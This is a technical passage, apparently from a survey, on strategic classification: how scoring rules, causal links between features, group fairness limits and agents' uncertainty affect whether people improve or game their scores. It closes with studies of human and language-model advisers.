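Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem assumes that all agents have the same options. *Multiagent Evaluation Mechanisms* (Alon, Dobson and colleagues, 2020) shows that simple weights may no longer be enough when agents differ. Its example has two types of student. For type A, studying raises the test mark by 4 and the homework mark by *p*, and cheating raises the homework mark by 9. For type B, the marks are swapped, so studying raises the homework mark by 4 and the test mark by *p*, and cheating raises the test mark by 9.

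For either type alone, the teacher can encourage studying by counting only the mark that cheating doesn't affect. The result for both together depends on *p*:

- If *p* is 6, equal weights work, because studying earns 10 points and cheating 9.
- If *p* is 4, no linear rule works. Type A studies only if the test weight is at least 1.25 times the homework weight, and type B only if the reverse is true. But the teacher can grade students by the lower of their two marks. Cheating doesn't raise the lower mark, so both types study.
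- If *p* is 1, no monotone rule works.

In the last case, a type A student who only studies gets 4 on the test and 1 on homework, and a type B student who only studies gets 1 and 4. By splitting their time equally between studying and cheating, a type A student could get 2 and 5, which is higher than type B's marks on both. To keep type A studying, the teacher would have to grade 4 and 1 higher than 1 and 4. To keep type B studying, the teacher would have to do the opposite.

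Alon and colleagues turn this into a general test. One agent can imitate another if some unacceptable plan gives it features at least as high as the other gets from an acceptable plan. The imitation is strict if every feature is higher. A monotone rule that works for everyone exists exactly when the principal can pick an acceptable plan for each type so that no cycle of imitation includes a strict one. In another of their examples, a nonlinear rule works for any number of types at once, while no linear rule works for more than one.

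When the population is varied, a κ of 1 for each type is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a single monotone rule to lead every type to choose the action. If κ is below 1 for any type, no monotone rule will lead that type to choose it.

### Scoring the same people repeatedly

A principal who scores people several times can incentivise some actions that fail the test in a single round. *Stateful Strategic Regression* (Harris, Heidari and Wu, 2021) extends Kleinberg and Raghavan's model to repeated rounds in which some kinds of effort carry over. For example, what students learn for one exam still helps them on the next, but cheating on the first does not.

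In the classroom where cheating and copying yield 5, κ for studying is 0.8. Suppose there are two terms, the two marks count equally, and all learning carries over. An hour of studying in the first term adds 2 points to the grade in each term, for a total of 4, while an hour of cheating adds 2.5, so the student studies. In the second term, studying adds 2 points and cheating still adds 2.5, so the student cheats. No rule can prevent cheating in the last term, because there is no later term in which the learning would raise the student's mark.

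Harris and colleagues study agents who plan ahead and care equally about every round. They show that a principal can bring about a wider range of effort with more rounds, and that linear rules remain as powerful as monotone ones, provided the weights can change from round to round.

*Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) models agents who discount the future and improvements that fade. In a single round, no classifier can encourage improvement if improving costs more per unit than gaming. Over many rounds, the effective cost of improving falls to 1 − *βγ* of the original, where *β* is the agent's foresight and *γ* is how well improvements last. If these are 0.9 and 0.8, the fraction is 0.28, and improvement can be encouraged unless it costs more than about 3.6 times as much per unit as gaming.

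## Finding a scoring rule that brings it about

Once the principal knows that a behaviour can be incentivised, it still has to choose the weights. Often many rules would work, and the principal wants one that also predicts well or gives different groups similar incentives. How hard it is to find such a rule depends mostly on how many features the principal wants agents to edit. Causal links between features change which rules work and how much accuracy the principal gives up by using them.

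### The condition a rule has to meet

Efthymiou and colleagues call an agent's effort β-desirable if the length of its desirable part is at least β times the length of the whole. In the heart-disease example, the habits' share of effort under the hypertension rule was 0.85, so the rule meets any target up to that value. The agent's response depends only on its costs and the total contributions *z*, so the principal can check a rule without simulating anyone's behaviour.

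With linear costs, the condition is that some desirable feature has a higher ratio *z*ᵢ/*c*ᵢ than every undesirable one. The agent then puts all its effort into desirable features, so the rule meets every target up to β = 1. If an undesirable feature has the highest ratio, the agent puts no effort into desirable ones.

With *p*-norm costs and *p* above 1, substituting the agent's best response into the definition gives the condition

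sum over desirable features of (*z*ᵢ/*c*ᵢ)^(2/(*p* − 1)) ≥ β²/(1 − β²) × the same sum over undesirable features.

When *p* is 2 and all prices are 1, this compares two lengths. The desirable part of *z* must be at least β/√(1 − β²) times as long as the undesirable part:

| Target β | Required ratio of lengths |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 0.80 | 1.33 |
| 0.90 | 2.06 |
| 0.95 | 3.04 |
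| 0.99 | 7.02 |

The last few points are expensive, and a target of exactly 1 would require every undesirable feature to contribute nothing to the score.

The definition measures how much effort goes into a feature but not whether that effort raises or lowers it. In the earlier example where a rule on body weight led patients to smoke more, *z* was (−0.6, 1), and the definition would count the effort spent on smoking more as a desirable share of 0.51. The principal should therefore also require that *z* is not negative for any desirable feature.

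### Averaging two good rules

A set of rules is convex if every weighted average of two rules in the set is also in the set. When the set is convex, standard methods can find the best rule in it, such as the most accurate one, without getting stuck at a poor solution.

The set of rules that meet a target is often not convex. In a counterexample from Efthymiou and colleagues, features 1 and 2 are desirable, feature 3 is undesirable, costs are Euclidean with equal prices, and the target is 1/√2, or about 0.71:

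| Total contributions *z* | Length of desirable part | Length of undesirable part | Desirable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Midpoint, (0.5, 0.5, 1) | 0.71 | 1 | 0.58 |

The first two rules meet the target and their average misses it.

The set is not convex because there are two desirable features and a rule can satisfy the principal by rewarding either. This does not depend on spillovers, since in the independent-feature model *z* is the list of weights and the same three rows are a counterexample there too. Links cannot make the set convex either if the principal can choose any weights. For a graph without loops, *C* is invertible, so each *z* corresponds to exactly one *h*, and the average of two rules gives the average of their contributions.

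Part of it also comes from measuring effort by length. The midpoint still offers one point in total for desirable edits, but splitting it between two features shortens the vector. If the principal added up units of effort instead, all three rules would have a desirable share of one half. With *p* = 2, the condition would then be a linear inequality, so the good rules would form a convex set.

Adding up units doesn't help when costs are linear. Efthymiou and colleagues give a second example with four equally costly features, of which only the first two are desirable. If *z* is (4, 7, 3, 6), the agent edits feature 2, and if *z* is (7, 4, 3, 6), it edits feature 1. If *z* is the average of these two vectors, (5.5, 5.5, 3, 6), the agent edits feature 4, which is undesirable.

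Links can matter more when the principal can't score every feature. The doctor in the heart-disease example can put weight only on the four medical conditions, and averaging then tends to help. With equal Euclidean costs, a rule that scores only diabetes gives the habits a share of 0.79, one that scores only hypertension gives 0.85, and one that weights the two equally gives 0.89. The same habits improve both conditions, so their contributions add up, while the effort on direct treatment is split between two features.

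Any rule with nonnegative weights on the four conditions gives the habits a share of at least 0.77, so a doctor with a target of 0.75 could choose those weights for accuracy alone. The 0.77 depends on the graph's weights, which are too large to be effect sizes, but averaging still gives a higher share if they are all a quarter as large. The shares are then 0.31 for diabetes, 0.37 for hypertension and 0.45 for both.

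### Cases where the search is easy

Efthymiou and colleagues prove that if only one feature is desirable, the good rules form a convex set for any *p* from 1 to 3. With *p* = 2, the desirable entry of *z* must be at least a fixed multiple of the length of the undesirable part. Averaging two good rules preserves this condition, because it averages their desirable entries, and the length of the averaged undesirable part is at most the average of the two lengths.

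This makes it straightforward to look for the most accurate rule that meets a target. Suppose a doctor can observe both diet and cholesterol, only diet is desirable, and one unit of better diet lowers cholesterol by 0.4 points. The most accurate rule puts a weight of 1 on cholesterol and 0 on diet. The target is again 0.71, so improving diet must raise the score at least as much as lowering cholesterol directly. The closest rule that does this has weights of 0.44 on diet and 0.74 on cholesterol, a squared distance of 0.26 from the most accurate rule. In the independent-feature model, the doctor would need weights of 0.5 and 0.5, a squared distance of 0.5. The link between diet and cholesterol roughly halves the squared distance because rewarding lower cholesterol already rewards a better diet.

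A link in the other direction means the principal must give up more accuracy to meet the target. Suppose a lender wants borrowers to pay off debt rather than open new cards, each unit of new credit improves utilisation by 0.5, and the most accurate weights are 0.5 on each feature. These weights would meet the target of 0.71 if there were no link, but with the link the lender has to lower the weight on new credit to 0.3 and raise the weight on utilisation to 0.6.

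Efthymiou and colleagues also state that the set is not convex whenever more than one feature is desirable. That is too strong. The exponent in their condition, 2/(*p* − 1), equals 1 when *p* is 3, so the condition is then linear in *z* however many features are desirable. Working through the other values gives:

| Exponent *p* in the cost | The good rules form a convex set if |
|---|---|
| At least 1 but below 3 | one feature is desirable |
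| 3 | always |
| Above 3 | one feature is undesirable |

This is of limited practical use, since most models use 1 or 2.

The set of good rules can be easy to search even when it is not convex. With linear costs, the agent edits a single feature, so the good rules divide into one convex set for each desirable feature. A principal with four desirable features can find the best rule in each of the four sets and keep the best of these.

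### Capping undesirable contributions

When several features are desirable, Efthymiou and colleagues suggest a simpler goal, which they present as a way to bound the effort that goes into undesirable features. The principal chooses a number γ and requires a suitable norm of the undesirable part of *z* to be at most γ. The set of scoring rules that meet this requirement is convex for any *p* from 1 to 3.

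The cap alone does not limit how much an agent edits undesirable features. Suppose there are two independent features, the second undesirable, and an agent is one point short of the pass mark. Under the weights (0, 1), the agent edits the second feature by 1 unit. Under (0, 0.1), which meets a cap of 0.1, the agent has to edit it by 10 units because each unit adds only 0.1 points. A principal could also meet any cap by dividing all the weights and the pass mark by a large enough number, which would not change anyone's behaviour.

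The principal also needs a floor under the desirable contributions, which the cap does not provide. With equal Euclidean costs, if the desirable part of *z* has a length of at least δ and the undesirable part at most γ, the desirable share is at least δ/√(δ² + γ²). A floor on length would make the set non-convex again, but the principal can use a linear floor instead. For example, requiring the entries of two desirable features to add up to at least √2·δ guarantees a length of δ. This excludes some good rules, such as those that reward only one of the two features and whose desirable part is exactly δ long.

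### When several actions are wanted at once

Kleinberg and Raghavan show that the search can be hard in a stronger sense. Their principal wants the agent to use only actions from an acceptable list, but also prefers some mixes of them to others, for instance those with as many different actions as possible. They prove that this problem is NP-hard, which means that no known efficient method works in every case.

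The proof translates an NP-hard network problem, finding the largest independent set, into a problem about incentives. An independent set is a group of points in a network with no line between any two of them. Each point becomes an acceptable action that raises that point's feature by 3 per unit of effort, and each line becomes an unacceptable action that raises the features at both of its ends by 2.

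Suppose the points are skills that pupils can practise, and each line is a crib sheet that covers two skills. Pupils can replace practice of both skills with the crib sheet, for less effort, just as studying could replace cheating and copying in the classroom example, so no monotone rule can lead them to practise both. If no crib sheet covers both skills, the school can get pupils to practise them by scoring only those two. An hour of practice then adds 3 to a pupil's score, while an hour with any crib sheet adds at most 2.

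With five skills in a ring and a crib sheet for each neighbouring pair, the school can encourage practice of at most two skills at once. You can check this by hand, but in a large network with no special structure, finding the largest set of skills the school can encourage together can be very difficult.

This result, too, has nothing to do with effects of one feature on another. Here, what makes the search hard is that the principal wants several actions and some unacceptable actions can replace two of them at once. Kleinberg and Raghavan also identify cases that are easy:

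- If the principal can encourage all the acceptable actions together (κ for the whole set is 1), it can choose the mix it likes best and then compute weights for it, provided its preferences are concave, as when it values variety.
- If there are only a few acceptable actions, the principal can try every combination. Four habits have only 15.
- If the principal wants a single action, the rules that bring it about form a convex set with flat sides, which is easy to search for the most accurate rule.

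Even when the principal has settled which actions it wants, the average of two good rules can be a bad one. In an example from Kleinberg and Raghavan with diminishing returns, one action raises only the first of three features, and another, like studying, raises the other two. One rule leads the agent to divide its effort 1/3 and 2/3 between these actions, and a second rule leads it to divide its effort 2/3 and 1/3. Under the average of the two rules, the agent also uses an action that works like cheating or copying. It has to spend only about 1% of its effort on such an action, so a principal who can tolerate a little undesirable effort might not mind.

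They also consider fitting the weights to past data while keeping agents to acceptable actions, and state that this can be NP-hard. With constant returns, it is much easier because some single action is always a best response. The principal can then solve one convex problem for each acceptable action and keep the rule that fits best.

### Two groups who learn from their peers

So far, the principal has faced one kind of agent. In their paper on equal incentives at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Efthymiou and colleagues study a principal who must not encourage desirable effort much more in one group than in another. The groups can differ in their costs and in what they know about the rule.

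Agents in this model don't see the rule. Each agent estimates the weights from the features and scores of other people in its own group, using least squares, the usual method for fitting a line to data. If several sets of weights fit equally well, the agent picks the smallest. For instance, if no one in a group has investments, its members can't learn how many points investments earn, so they assume investments earn none.

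Let Πₖ be the matrix that keeps the part of the rule group *k* can learn and removes the rest, and let *K*ₖ be the group's cost matrix. An agent in the group then makes the effort

*e*ₖ = *K*ₖ⁻¹*C*Πₖ*h*.

An outside body, such as a regulator, gives each feature a desirability score and chooses how to measure the gap between the groups' efforts, weighted by these scores. Two natural measures are the sum of the absolute differences over all features and the sum of the squared differences. The principal then sets a tolerance, *t*, and picks the best rule whose gap is at most *t*.

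In one of the paper's numerical examples, two independent features have true weights of 0.5 each and desirability scores of 1 and 0.75. Two groups have the same costs, but one can learn only the first feature's weight and the other only the second's. If the principal publishes the true weights, each group works on a feature that the other ignores, so the absolute gap is 0.5 + 0.375 = 0.875. With a tolerance of 0.5 for this gap, the permitted weights closest to the true ones are 0.26 and 0.32.

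Differences in cost can also force the principal to weaken the rule. Suppose both groups know the rule, every edit costs the second group twice as much, and only the first of two features is desirable. The second group then puts in half as much desirable effort as the first, whatever the weights are. The principal can narrow the gap only by making desirable effort less rewarding for everyone.

Suppose the features are independent and the true weights are 0.6 and 0.8, so that the two groups' desirable efforts are 0.6 and 0.3. Limiting the gap between the groups to 0.1 reduces these efforts to 0.2 and 0.1, and the squared distance between the rule's weights and the true weights is 0.16. If each unit of the desirable feature also raises the other feature by 0.5, the second weight encourages desirable effort too, so the principal has to reduce both weights. The closest permitted rule then has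 weights of −0.04 and 0.48 and produces the same efforts of 0.2 and 0.1, but its squared distance is 0.51, about three times as large. Because the limit lowers both groups' efforts in each case, a regulator that wants disadvantaged people to make more desirable effort should also set a minimum level.

### What equal incentives cost the principal

Efthymiou and colleagues derive upper limits on what the principal loses by respecting the tolerance, both for a principal who wants accuracy and for one who wants to raise people's true outcomes ("social welfare"). They restrict the weights to a total length of at most 1.

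Their accuracy objective is the squared distance between the published weights and the true ones. This generally differs from the average prediction error, which also depends on how the features vary and how agents respond. The objective also doesn't measure how many people are misclassified.

For gap measures that give a convex set of permitted rules, the broadest bounds limit the loss in accuracy to 4 if the true weights have length at most 1. They limit the loss in welfare to 2*W*, where *W* is the improvement in true outcomes that the best unrestricted rule would bring about. For the absolute and squared gaps, the welfare bound falls to about 1.41*W*.

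A simpler argument gives better bounds for both of these measures. If all of a rule's weights are zero, nobody makes any effort, so the rule has no gap and is always permitted. The best permitted rule is at least as good, so the principal loses at most 1 in accuracy and *W* in welfare.

More informative bounds use the shape of the permitted set. With the absolute gap, the set can be a polyhedron, a shape with flat sides. The accuracy bound then depends on how far the true weights exceed the tolerance, and is zero if they don't exceed it. This bound can fail if the vector of true weights is longer than 1. Suppose one feature has a true weight of 2, the length limit allows a weight of 1, and the gap limit allows only 0.5. The gap limit then raises the squared error from 1 to 2.25, a loss of 1.25, but the bound is 0.25. With the squared gap, the permitted set can be an ellipsoid, a stretched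 sphere. If it lies within the length limit, the welfare loss is exactly *W* minus a constant times √*t*.

Some regulators might object only when an already advantaged group gets the stronger incentives. The gap is then the advantaged group's squared desirable effort minus the other group's. Because of the subtraction, the permitted rules generally do not form a convex set. Efthymiou and colleagues drop the subtracted term, which leaves an ellipsoid of rules that all respect the original tolerance. They also bound the extra loss from using this smaller set.

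Dropping that term caps the advantaged group's desirable effort regardless of how much the other group does. If the other group's costs are twice as high, this lowers the largest permitted effort by about 13%. If they are only 10% higher, the original limit would allow 2.4 times as much effort as the ellipsoid does. The restriction therefore rules out the most effort unnecessarily when the groups are similar. For this gap measure, the method also requires the advantaged group to be able to learn the whole rule.

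### Experiments on income and credit data

Efthymiou and colleagues tested the trade-off on two public datasets. The first, ADULT, contains US census records often used to predict income. Their causal graph for it had eight features: sex, age, whether a person comes from a Western country, marriage, education, type of employer, occupation and working hours. They treated education, type of employer and occupation as desirable. They took the graph's arrows from earlier work but drew the weights at random.

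The experiments used logistic regression to fit the true scoring weights and split the population in three separate ways: by age (35 and under, or over 35), by country (Western or other) and by education (with or without high school). Each group could learn the five directions in which its members' features varied most. The groups had equal costs in one set of runs, every edit cost one group twice as much as the other in a second, and the cost matrices were random in a third.

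With equal costs and a limit on the absolute gap, the education split lost the most accuracy at tight tolerances and recovered most slowly as the tolerance grew. The groups in this split differ in the features that count as desirable, so the limit restricts some of the most predictive weights. When one group's costs were doubled, the age and country splits also lost a good deal of accuracy at the tightest tolerances, but they recovered much sooner than the education split. With equal costs, social welfare was close to its unrestricted level at most tolerances.

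The second dataset covers credit-card clients in Taiwan, and its graph has six features, including payment history, education and credit limit. Payment history, bill payments and education were desirable, and the splits were by age, education and marital status. The cost settings were similar. Accuracy recovered fairly quickly for all three splits.

To explain this, the paper measures how far the two groups in a split learn about the same parts of the rule, on a scale where 1 means exactly the same parts. The overlap was 0.93 for age and 0.80 for education and marital status. The lowest possible value here is 0.80, because each group's information covers five of the six directions, so any two groups must share at least four.

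The accuracy bounds that use the shape of the permitted set followed the actual losses closely as the tolerance grew. The welfare bounds stayed almost constant while the actual losses often fell quickly, so these bounds would be a poor guide to choosing a tolerance.

Neither experiment measured how people actually respond to a rule, and the equal-cost runs let agents change their age or sex as easily as their education. Such edits don't count towards the gap, but they affect the welfare results. The finding that equal incentives cause the largest loss when groups differ in the desirable features follows from the structure of the model, so it is more credible than the exact shape of any curve.

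### Equal acceptance rates

Alhanouti and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, find that two better-known fairness rules can each widen the gap in incentives between groups. One requires the same acceptance rate in each group. The other requires the same true-positive rate, which is the share of qualified people who are accepted.

In their model, a firm sets a pass mark for each group on a single score, and people choose whether to improve, manipulate their score or do nothing. Improving costs more than manipulating but tends to raise the score more, and it makes people qualified. When the firm ignores these responses, equalising either rate can reduce a disadvantaged group's incentive to improve. This can happen even if the groups now face the same costs and differ only in their past qualifications or scores.

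This may be because both rules constrain who passes but not what people do to pass. If the firm equalises acceptance by lowering the disadvantaged group's pass mark, some people in that group pass without changing anything and no longer have a reason to improve.

In simulations based on US credit-score statistics, Alhanouti and Naghizadeh find that a firm can meet the same fairness rules while preserving, or even strengthening, the incentive to improve if it anticipates people's responses. Their model has only one score, so the conflict between equal acceptance and equal incentives does not depend on causal links between features.

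## Agents who do not know the rule or the links

So far, we have assumed that agents know the scoring rule and how the features affect one another, but few real people do. A borrower may know that credit utilisation counts for a lot without knowing how many points they would gain by lowering it. A patient may doubt that a better diet will lower their cholesterol much. This uncertainty changes which edits are worth making and can steer agents away from the changes a principal most wants.

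### A safety margin

Efthymiou and colleagues describe the agent's beliefs with normal (Gaussian) distributions. The agent knows which arrows the causal graph contains but may be unsure of the rule's weights, of the arrows' weights, or of both. It looks for the lowest-cost edits that let it pass with probability at least 1 − δ. If δ is 0.1, for example, it wants to be 90% sure of passing. (In their work on equal incentives, Efthymiou and colleagues instead have agents estimate the rule from their peers.)

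Suppose the agent's beliefs about the total contributions *z* are normal, with mean *μ* and covariance matrix Σ. The number of points it gains from edits *e* is then also normal, with mean *μ*ᵀ*e* and standard deviation √(*e*ᵀΣ*e*). Let Φ(*x*) be the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. A normal variable exceeds its mean minus *k* standard deviations with probability 1 − δ, where *k* = Φ⁻¹(1 − δ). The agent therefore needs

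*μ*ᵀ*e* − *k*√(*e*ᵀΣ*e*) ≥ α.

An agent who knows the rule aims for exactly α points, while an unsure agent aims for more, by a margin that grows with its uncertainty about the points it will earn. The multiplier *k* is 0 when δ is 0.5, so the agent then acts as if its average beliefs were certainly true. As δ falls, *k* rises to 0.84 at δ = 0.2, 1.28 at δ = 0.1 and 2.33 at δ = 0.01. For any δ up to 0.5, the edits that satisfy the condition form a convex set, so standard methods can find the one that takes the least effort.

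### When no effort is enough

Doubling every edit doubles both the expected gain and its standard deviation, so extra effort can't make up for a poor ratio between the two. The best ratio that any mix of edits can achieve is

*S* = ‖Σ^(−1/2)*μ*‖ = √(*μ*ᵀΣ⁻¹*μ*).

The agent can reach its target only if *S* is greater than *k*, or equivalently if δ > Φ(−*S*). Suppose each unit of the only feature an agent can edit adds 1 point to the score in expectation, with a standard deviation of 0.5. *S* is then 2, and Φ(−2) is 0.023. The edit therefore has a 2.3% chance of lowering the score, so the agent can never be 97.7% sure of passing, however large the edit.

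The preprint gives this threshold as Φ⁻¹(−*S*), which is undefined because Φ⁻¹ takes a probability and −*S* is negative. The steps of its proof lead to Φ(−*S*).

The model does not specify what agents do when they can't reach the target. Presumably some would give up and others would settle for a lower chance of passing. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues) avoids the problem by having agents maximise expected utility, so each agent weighs the chance of passing it can achieve against the cost.

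### Spreading effort to reduce risk

With linear costs and a known rule, an agent edits only the feature with the best ratio of contribution to cost, but an unsure agent may edit several. Suppose two features each have an expected contribution of 1, a standard deviation of 0.5 and a cost of 1 per unit, the agent's errors about them are unrelated, and δ is 0.1. The agent needs 2.78 units of effort to close a shortfall of 1 by editing one feature, but only 1.83 if it divides its effort equally, because it is unlikely to have badly overestimated both.

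The agent may edit a second feature even if its expected contribution is smaller than the first's. Once the agent is editing the first feature, another unit of it raises the expected score by 1 point but also raises the safety margin by 0.64 points, for a net gain of 0.36. A small edit to an unrelated feature adds almost nothing to the margin. The agent will therefore edit any unrelated feature whose expected contribution is above 0.36 points per unit, though it would ignore that feature if it knew the rule.

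With equal Euclidean costs, agents already spread their effort, and doubt changes the proportions. If the agent's errors about different contributions are uncorrelated, its effort on feature *i* is proportional to

*μ*ᵢ/(*a* + *bv*ᵢ),

where *v*ᵢ is the variance of the feature's contribution and *a* and *b* are positive numbers that are the same for every feature. More effort on a feature adds expected points at a rate of *μ*ᵢ, but it also adds to the safety margin at a rate proportional to *v*ᵢ*e*ᵢ. Of two features with the same expected contribution, the one the agent understands better gets more effort.

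Efthymiou and colleagues also state that effort on a feature falls as its variance rises. This holds for effort relative to other features, but the absolute effort may not fall, because *a* and *b* change too. For example, an agent who can edit only one feature has to edit it more when less sure of the effect.

### Why doubt can count against upstream features

An edit to an upstream feature earns points through everything it affects. An agent who is unsure how much the rule rewards each of those effects faces all of that uncertainty when making the one edit.

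In the heart-disease example, the doctor scores only medical conditions, and the patient's habits affect several of them. Suppose the patient's belief about the weight on each condition has a standard deviation of σ, with uncorrelated errors. The patient's uncertainty about how much the score will change is then σ per unit for treating one condition directly and 1.69σ for improving diet, which affects all four conditions. It is 1.64σ for activity, 1.06σ for smoking and 0.91σ for alcohol.

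Efthymiou and colleagues simulated patients with such beliefs. The patients know the causal graph, have equal Euclidean costs and know that the rule gives no weight to habits. In each of four cases, they expect a weight of 1 on one condition and 0 on the other three, but they are unsure about all four. The simulations showed the habits' share of effort (measured by length) falling as σ rose, whichever condition the patients expected the rule to score. Working through the model with δ = 0.1 gives these shares:

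| Condition the patient expects the rule to score | σ = 0 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | Limit, σ near 0.78 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Obesity | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Diabetes | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Hyperlipidaemia | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.29 |

Above the limit, no effort makes the patient 90% sure of passing. In all four cases, the target is achievable only if *k*σ is below 1. (The general formula for *S* doesn't apply directly, because the contributions of eight features depend on only four uncertain weights and Σ has no inverse.)

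The shares depend on σ and δ only through the product *k*σ, so a patient who insists on a higher chance of passing behaves like one who knows less. With σ = 0.5 and hypertension as the expected target, the share is 0.77 if δ is 0.3, 0.69 if it is 0.2 and 0.53 if it is 0.05. If δ is below 0.023, the patient can't reach the target. The shortfall α doesn't affect the shares because, with these costs, every edit grows in proportion to α.

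### What the unsure patient does

The shares hide some odd behaviour. Here are the edits for a shortfall of 1 when the patient expects the rule to score hypertension:

| Feature | Known rule | σ = 0.5, δ = 0.1 | Same, but improvements only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Diet | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Activity | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Smoking | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Hypertension | 0.29 | 1.43 | 1.72 |
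| Diabetes | 0 | −0.42 | 0 |
| Hyperlipidaemia | 0 | −0.35 | 0 |
| Obesity | 0 | −0.35 | 0 |

To be 90% sure of gaining 1 point, the patient aims for about 3, and the cost is nearly four times what it would be if the rule were known. The patient also deliberately makes diabetes, hyperlipidaemia and obesity worse.

This happens because a normal distribution centred on zero makes positive and negative weights equally likely, so the patient thinks the doctor is as likely to deduct points for better blood sugar as to award them. Any change in diabetes then only adds risk, so the patient offsets some of the improvement that better habits bring. If patients can only improve their features, the habits' share hardly changes (0.57 instead of 0.58), but diet and activity nearly disappear. Cutting down on smoking is less affected because it has a slightly larger effect on hypertension than diet does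 and smaller effects on everything else.

These findings do not extend to other rules as directly as Efthymiou and colleagues suggest. Any rule on the four conditions combines the four they tested, and the expected contributions combine in the same way, but the patient's response does not. If the patient expects a weight of 1 on every condition, a unit of diet earns 3.38 points with a standard deviation of 1.69σ, so diet is only half as risky per point as direct treatment. The habits' share is then 0.93 under a known rule and still 0.91 at the highest uncertainty at which the patient can pass. A doctor who spreads the weight over several conditions, and lets patients know this, would lose little from patients' uncertainty about the exact weights.

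Correlations between the agent's errors also matter, and they sometimes make the agent's uncertainty useful to the principal. Suppose the patient knows that the rule gives a weight of 1 to exactly one of the four conditions but doesn't know which. With equal linear costs, the patient can guarantee a pass by improving diet by 1.19α, because diet improves every condition by at least 0.84 per unit. Guaranteeing a pass through direct treatment would mean treating all four conditions, at a cost of 4α. If the doctor revealed that the rule scores hypertension, the patient would treat hypertension instead, at a cost of α.

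### Uncertain links

An agent may know the rule but not how strongly one feature affects another. As in the previous case, Efthymiou and colleagues model the agent's beliefs about the arrows' weights as normally distributed and the agent's problem as convex. This approach works for the heart-disease graph, where every path has a single arrow. On a longer path, the effect is the product of the arrows' weights, and the product of two uncertain, normally distributed weights is not normally distributed.

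The path from diet through body fat to cholesterol has weights of 0.5 and 0.4. If the patient's uncertainty about each weight is half its size and the errors are independent, the product of the weights has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.15. An uncertainty of 50% about each arrow therefore becomes 75% for the path. The distribution is also skewed, with about a 4% chance that the effect is negative, compared with 9% for a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation.

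The convexity result for uncertain links therefore needs a graph in which no path that affects the score has more than one uncertain arrow, unless the agent has normally distributed beliefs about the total effects instead of the separate arrows. Beliefs about total effects may be closer to how people think, since a patient is more likely to have a view on whether dieting lowers cholesterol than on each step in between.

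When the agent is unsure of both the rule and the links, even a single arrow leads to a product of uncertain quantities. Efthymiou and colleagues state that the agent's problem is then non-convex in general. Their example has one feature whose contribution is the product of two standard normal variables. No edit can give this agent even a 50% chance of passing, so for δ up to 0.5 the set of edits that satisfy the condition is empty, and therefore convex. The example shows non-convexity only for agents who would accept a chance below 50%. More cautious agents may well face a non-convex problem too when they have several features to edit.

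For graphs that divide into causes and effects, like the heart-disease graph, Efthymiou and colleagues conclude that if only the links are uncertain, the errors about different features' contributions are uncorrelated, so the simple formula for effort applies. This result needs the added assumption that the agent's beliefs about the arrows are uncorrelated. The proof relies on different causes having different arrows, but an agent's errors about different arrows can still be correlated. For example, a patient who distrusts lifestyle advice in general will doubt the effects of diet and exercise together, and dividing effort between the two then does less to reduce the risk.

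### Should the principal reveal the rule?

*Strategic Classification in the Dark*, by Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, studies agents who try to learn a hidden classifier and then game it. It defines the "price of opacity" as the difference in prediction error between an opaque classifier and a transparent one. Opacity may also harm a principal who cares about effort, since patients in the heart-disease simulations put a smaller share of their effort into habits when they were less sure of the rule.

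A principal can reveal information that is true but incomplete, rather than keeping its rule fully secret or disclosing all of it. In the model of Cohen and colleagues, the principal chooses how much to reveal in order to make its classifications more accurate. Partial disclosure could also help a principal encourage desirable effort.

Suppose the doctor tells patients that the rule scores only hypertension but doesn't say how many points it awards. Every edit now earns points in proportion to its effect on hypertension, so uncertainty about the weight makes all edits riskier to the same degree. With Euclidean costs, the habits' share returns to 0.85, as under a known rule. The patient's cost is still higher than under full disclosure, at 1.49α instead of 0.53α when σ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1. But with linear costs, the doctor in the one-in-four example would do better to tell patients nothing.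 So the principal needs some idea of patients' costs and current beliefs before deciding what to announce.

### How people choose

People may also spread their effort when they are certain of the rule. The user study in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* asked 100 participants in the United States to advise a relative on how to prepare a college application. A bar chart showed them the true weights on either two or four features, such as a résumé and an interview. They had 10 hours to divide among the features. Each of the first four hours spent on a feature raised it by 5 points, each of the next four by 2.5, and each further hour by 1.

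When the weights were similar, 35 of 52 participants found an optimal allocation, but only 6 of 48 did when the weights were unequal. On average, participants with unequal weights spent 2.1 hours too few on the most important feature when there were two features and 4.1 when there were four. In the four-feature version, 18 of the 24 participants spent time on a LinkedIn profile, although any time spent there was a mistake.

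The study attributes most of this to people underrating large weights and overrating small ones. It also suggests that some participants may dislike leaving a feature untouched. When weights were similar, some put too much time into the résumé, which had the lowest starting score. An agent who doubts the rule may spread effort in much the same way, so a principal who observes only effort could easily mistake one cause for the other. Publishing the weights would remove doubt, but it would not have helped these participants, who had already seen them.

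Because this study had no spillovers, it doesn't test whether people notice that an upstream edit can earn points through features further down.

### How language models choose

In *How Strategic Agents Respond*, the language models GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 each advised 1,000 simulated people in each of five settings without seeing the scoring rule. The theoretical best response, by contrast, assumes an agent who knows the direction in which the score rises fastest.

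Lack of access to the rule often did little to reduce the score gain. In the hiring setting, GPT-5's advice raised the average score by 0.312, compared with 0.273 for the theoretical response. In the law-school setting, the gains were 0.083 and 0.081. The models could exceed the theoretical gain because they sometimes recommended more effort than the gain was worth.

In the loan setting, by contrast, the theoretical response raised scores by 0.095, but GPT-5's advice raised them by only 0.002, and the other two models did little better. The theoretical agent put most of its effort into taking out more real-estate loans, which the study treats as having no effect on repayment. GPT-5 almost ignored these loans and recommended lower debt, lower credit utilisation and a higher income, as a financial adviser might.

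Such advice may suit the principal better than a well-informed response would. When the study used a neural network to define true creditworthiness, GPT-5's advice improved it by 0.092, compared with 0.025 for the theoretical response. Neither had much effect when the scoring rule itself defined true creditworthiness. An agent who doesn't know a rule's quirks can't exploit them, and may instead make changes that lenders generally approve of.

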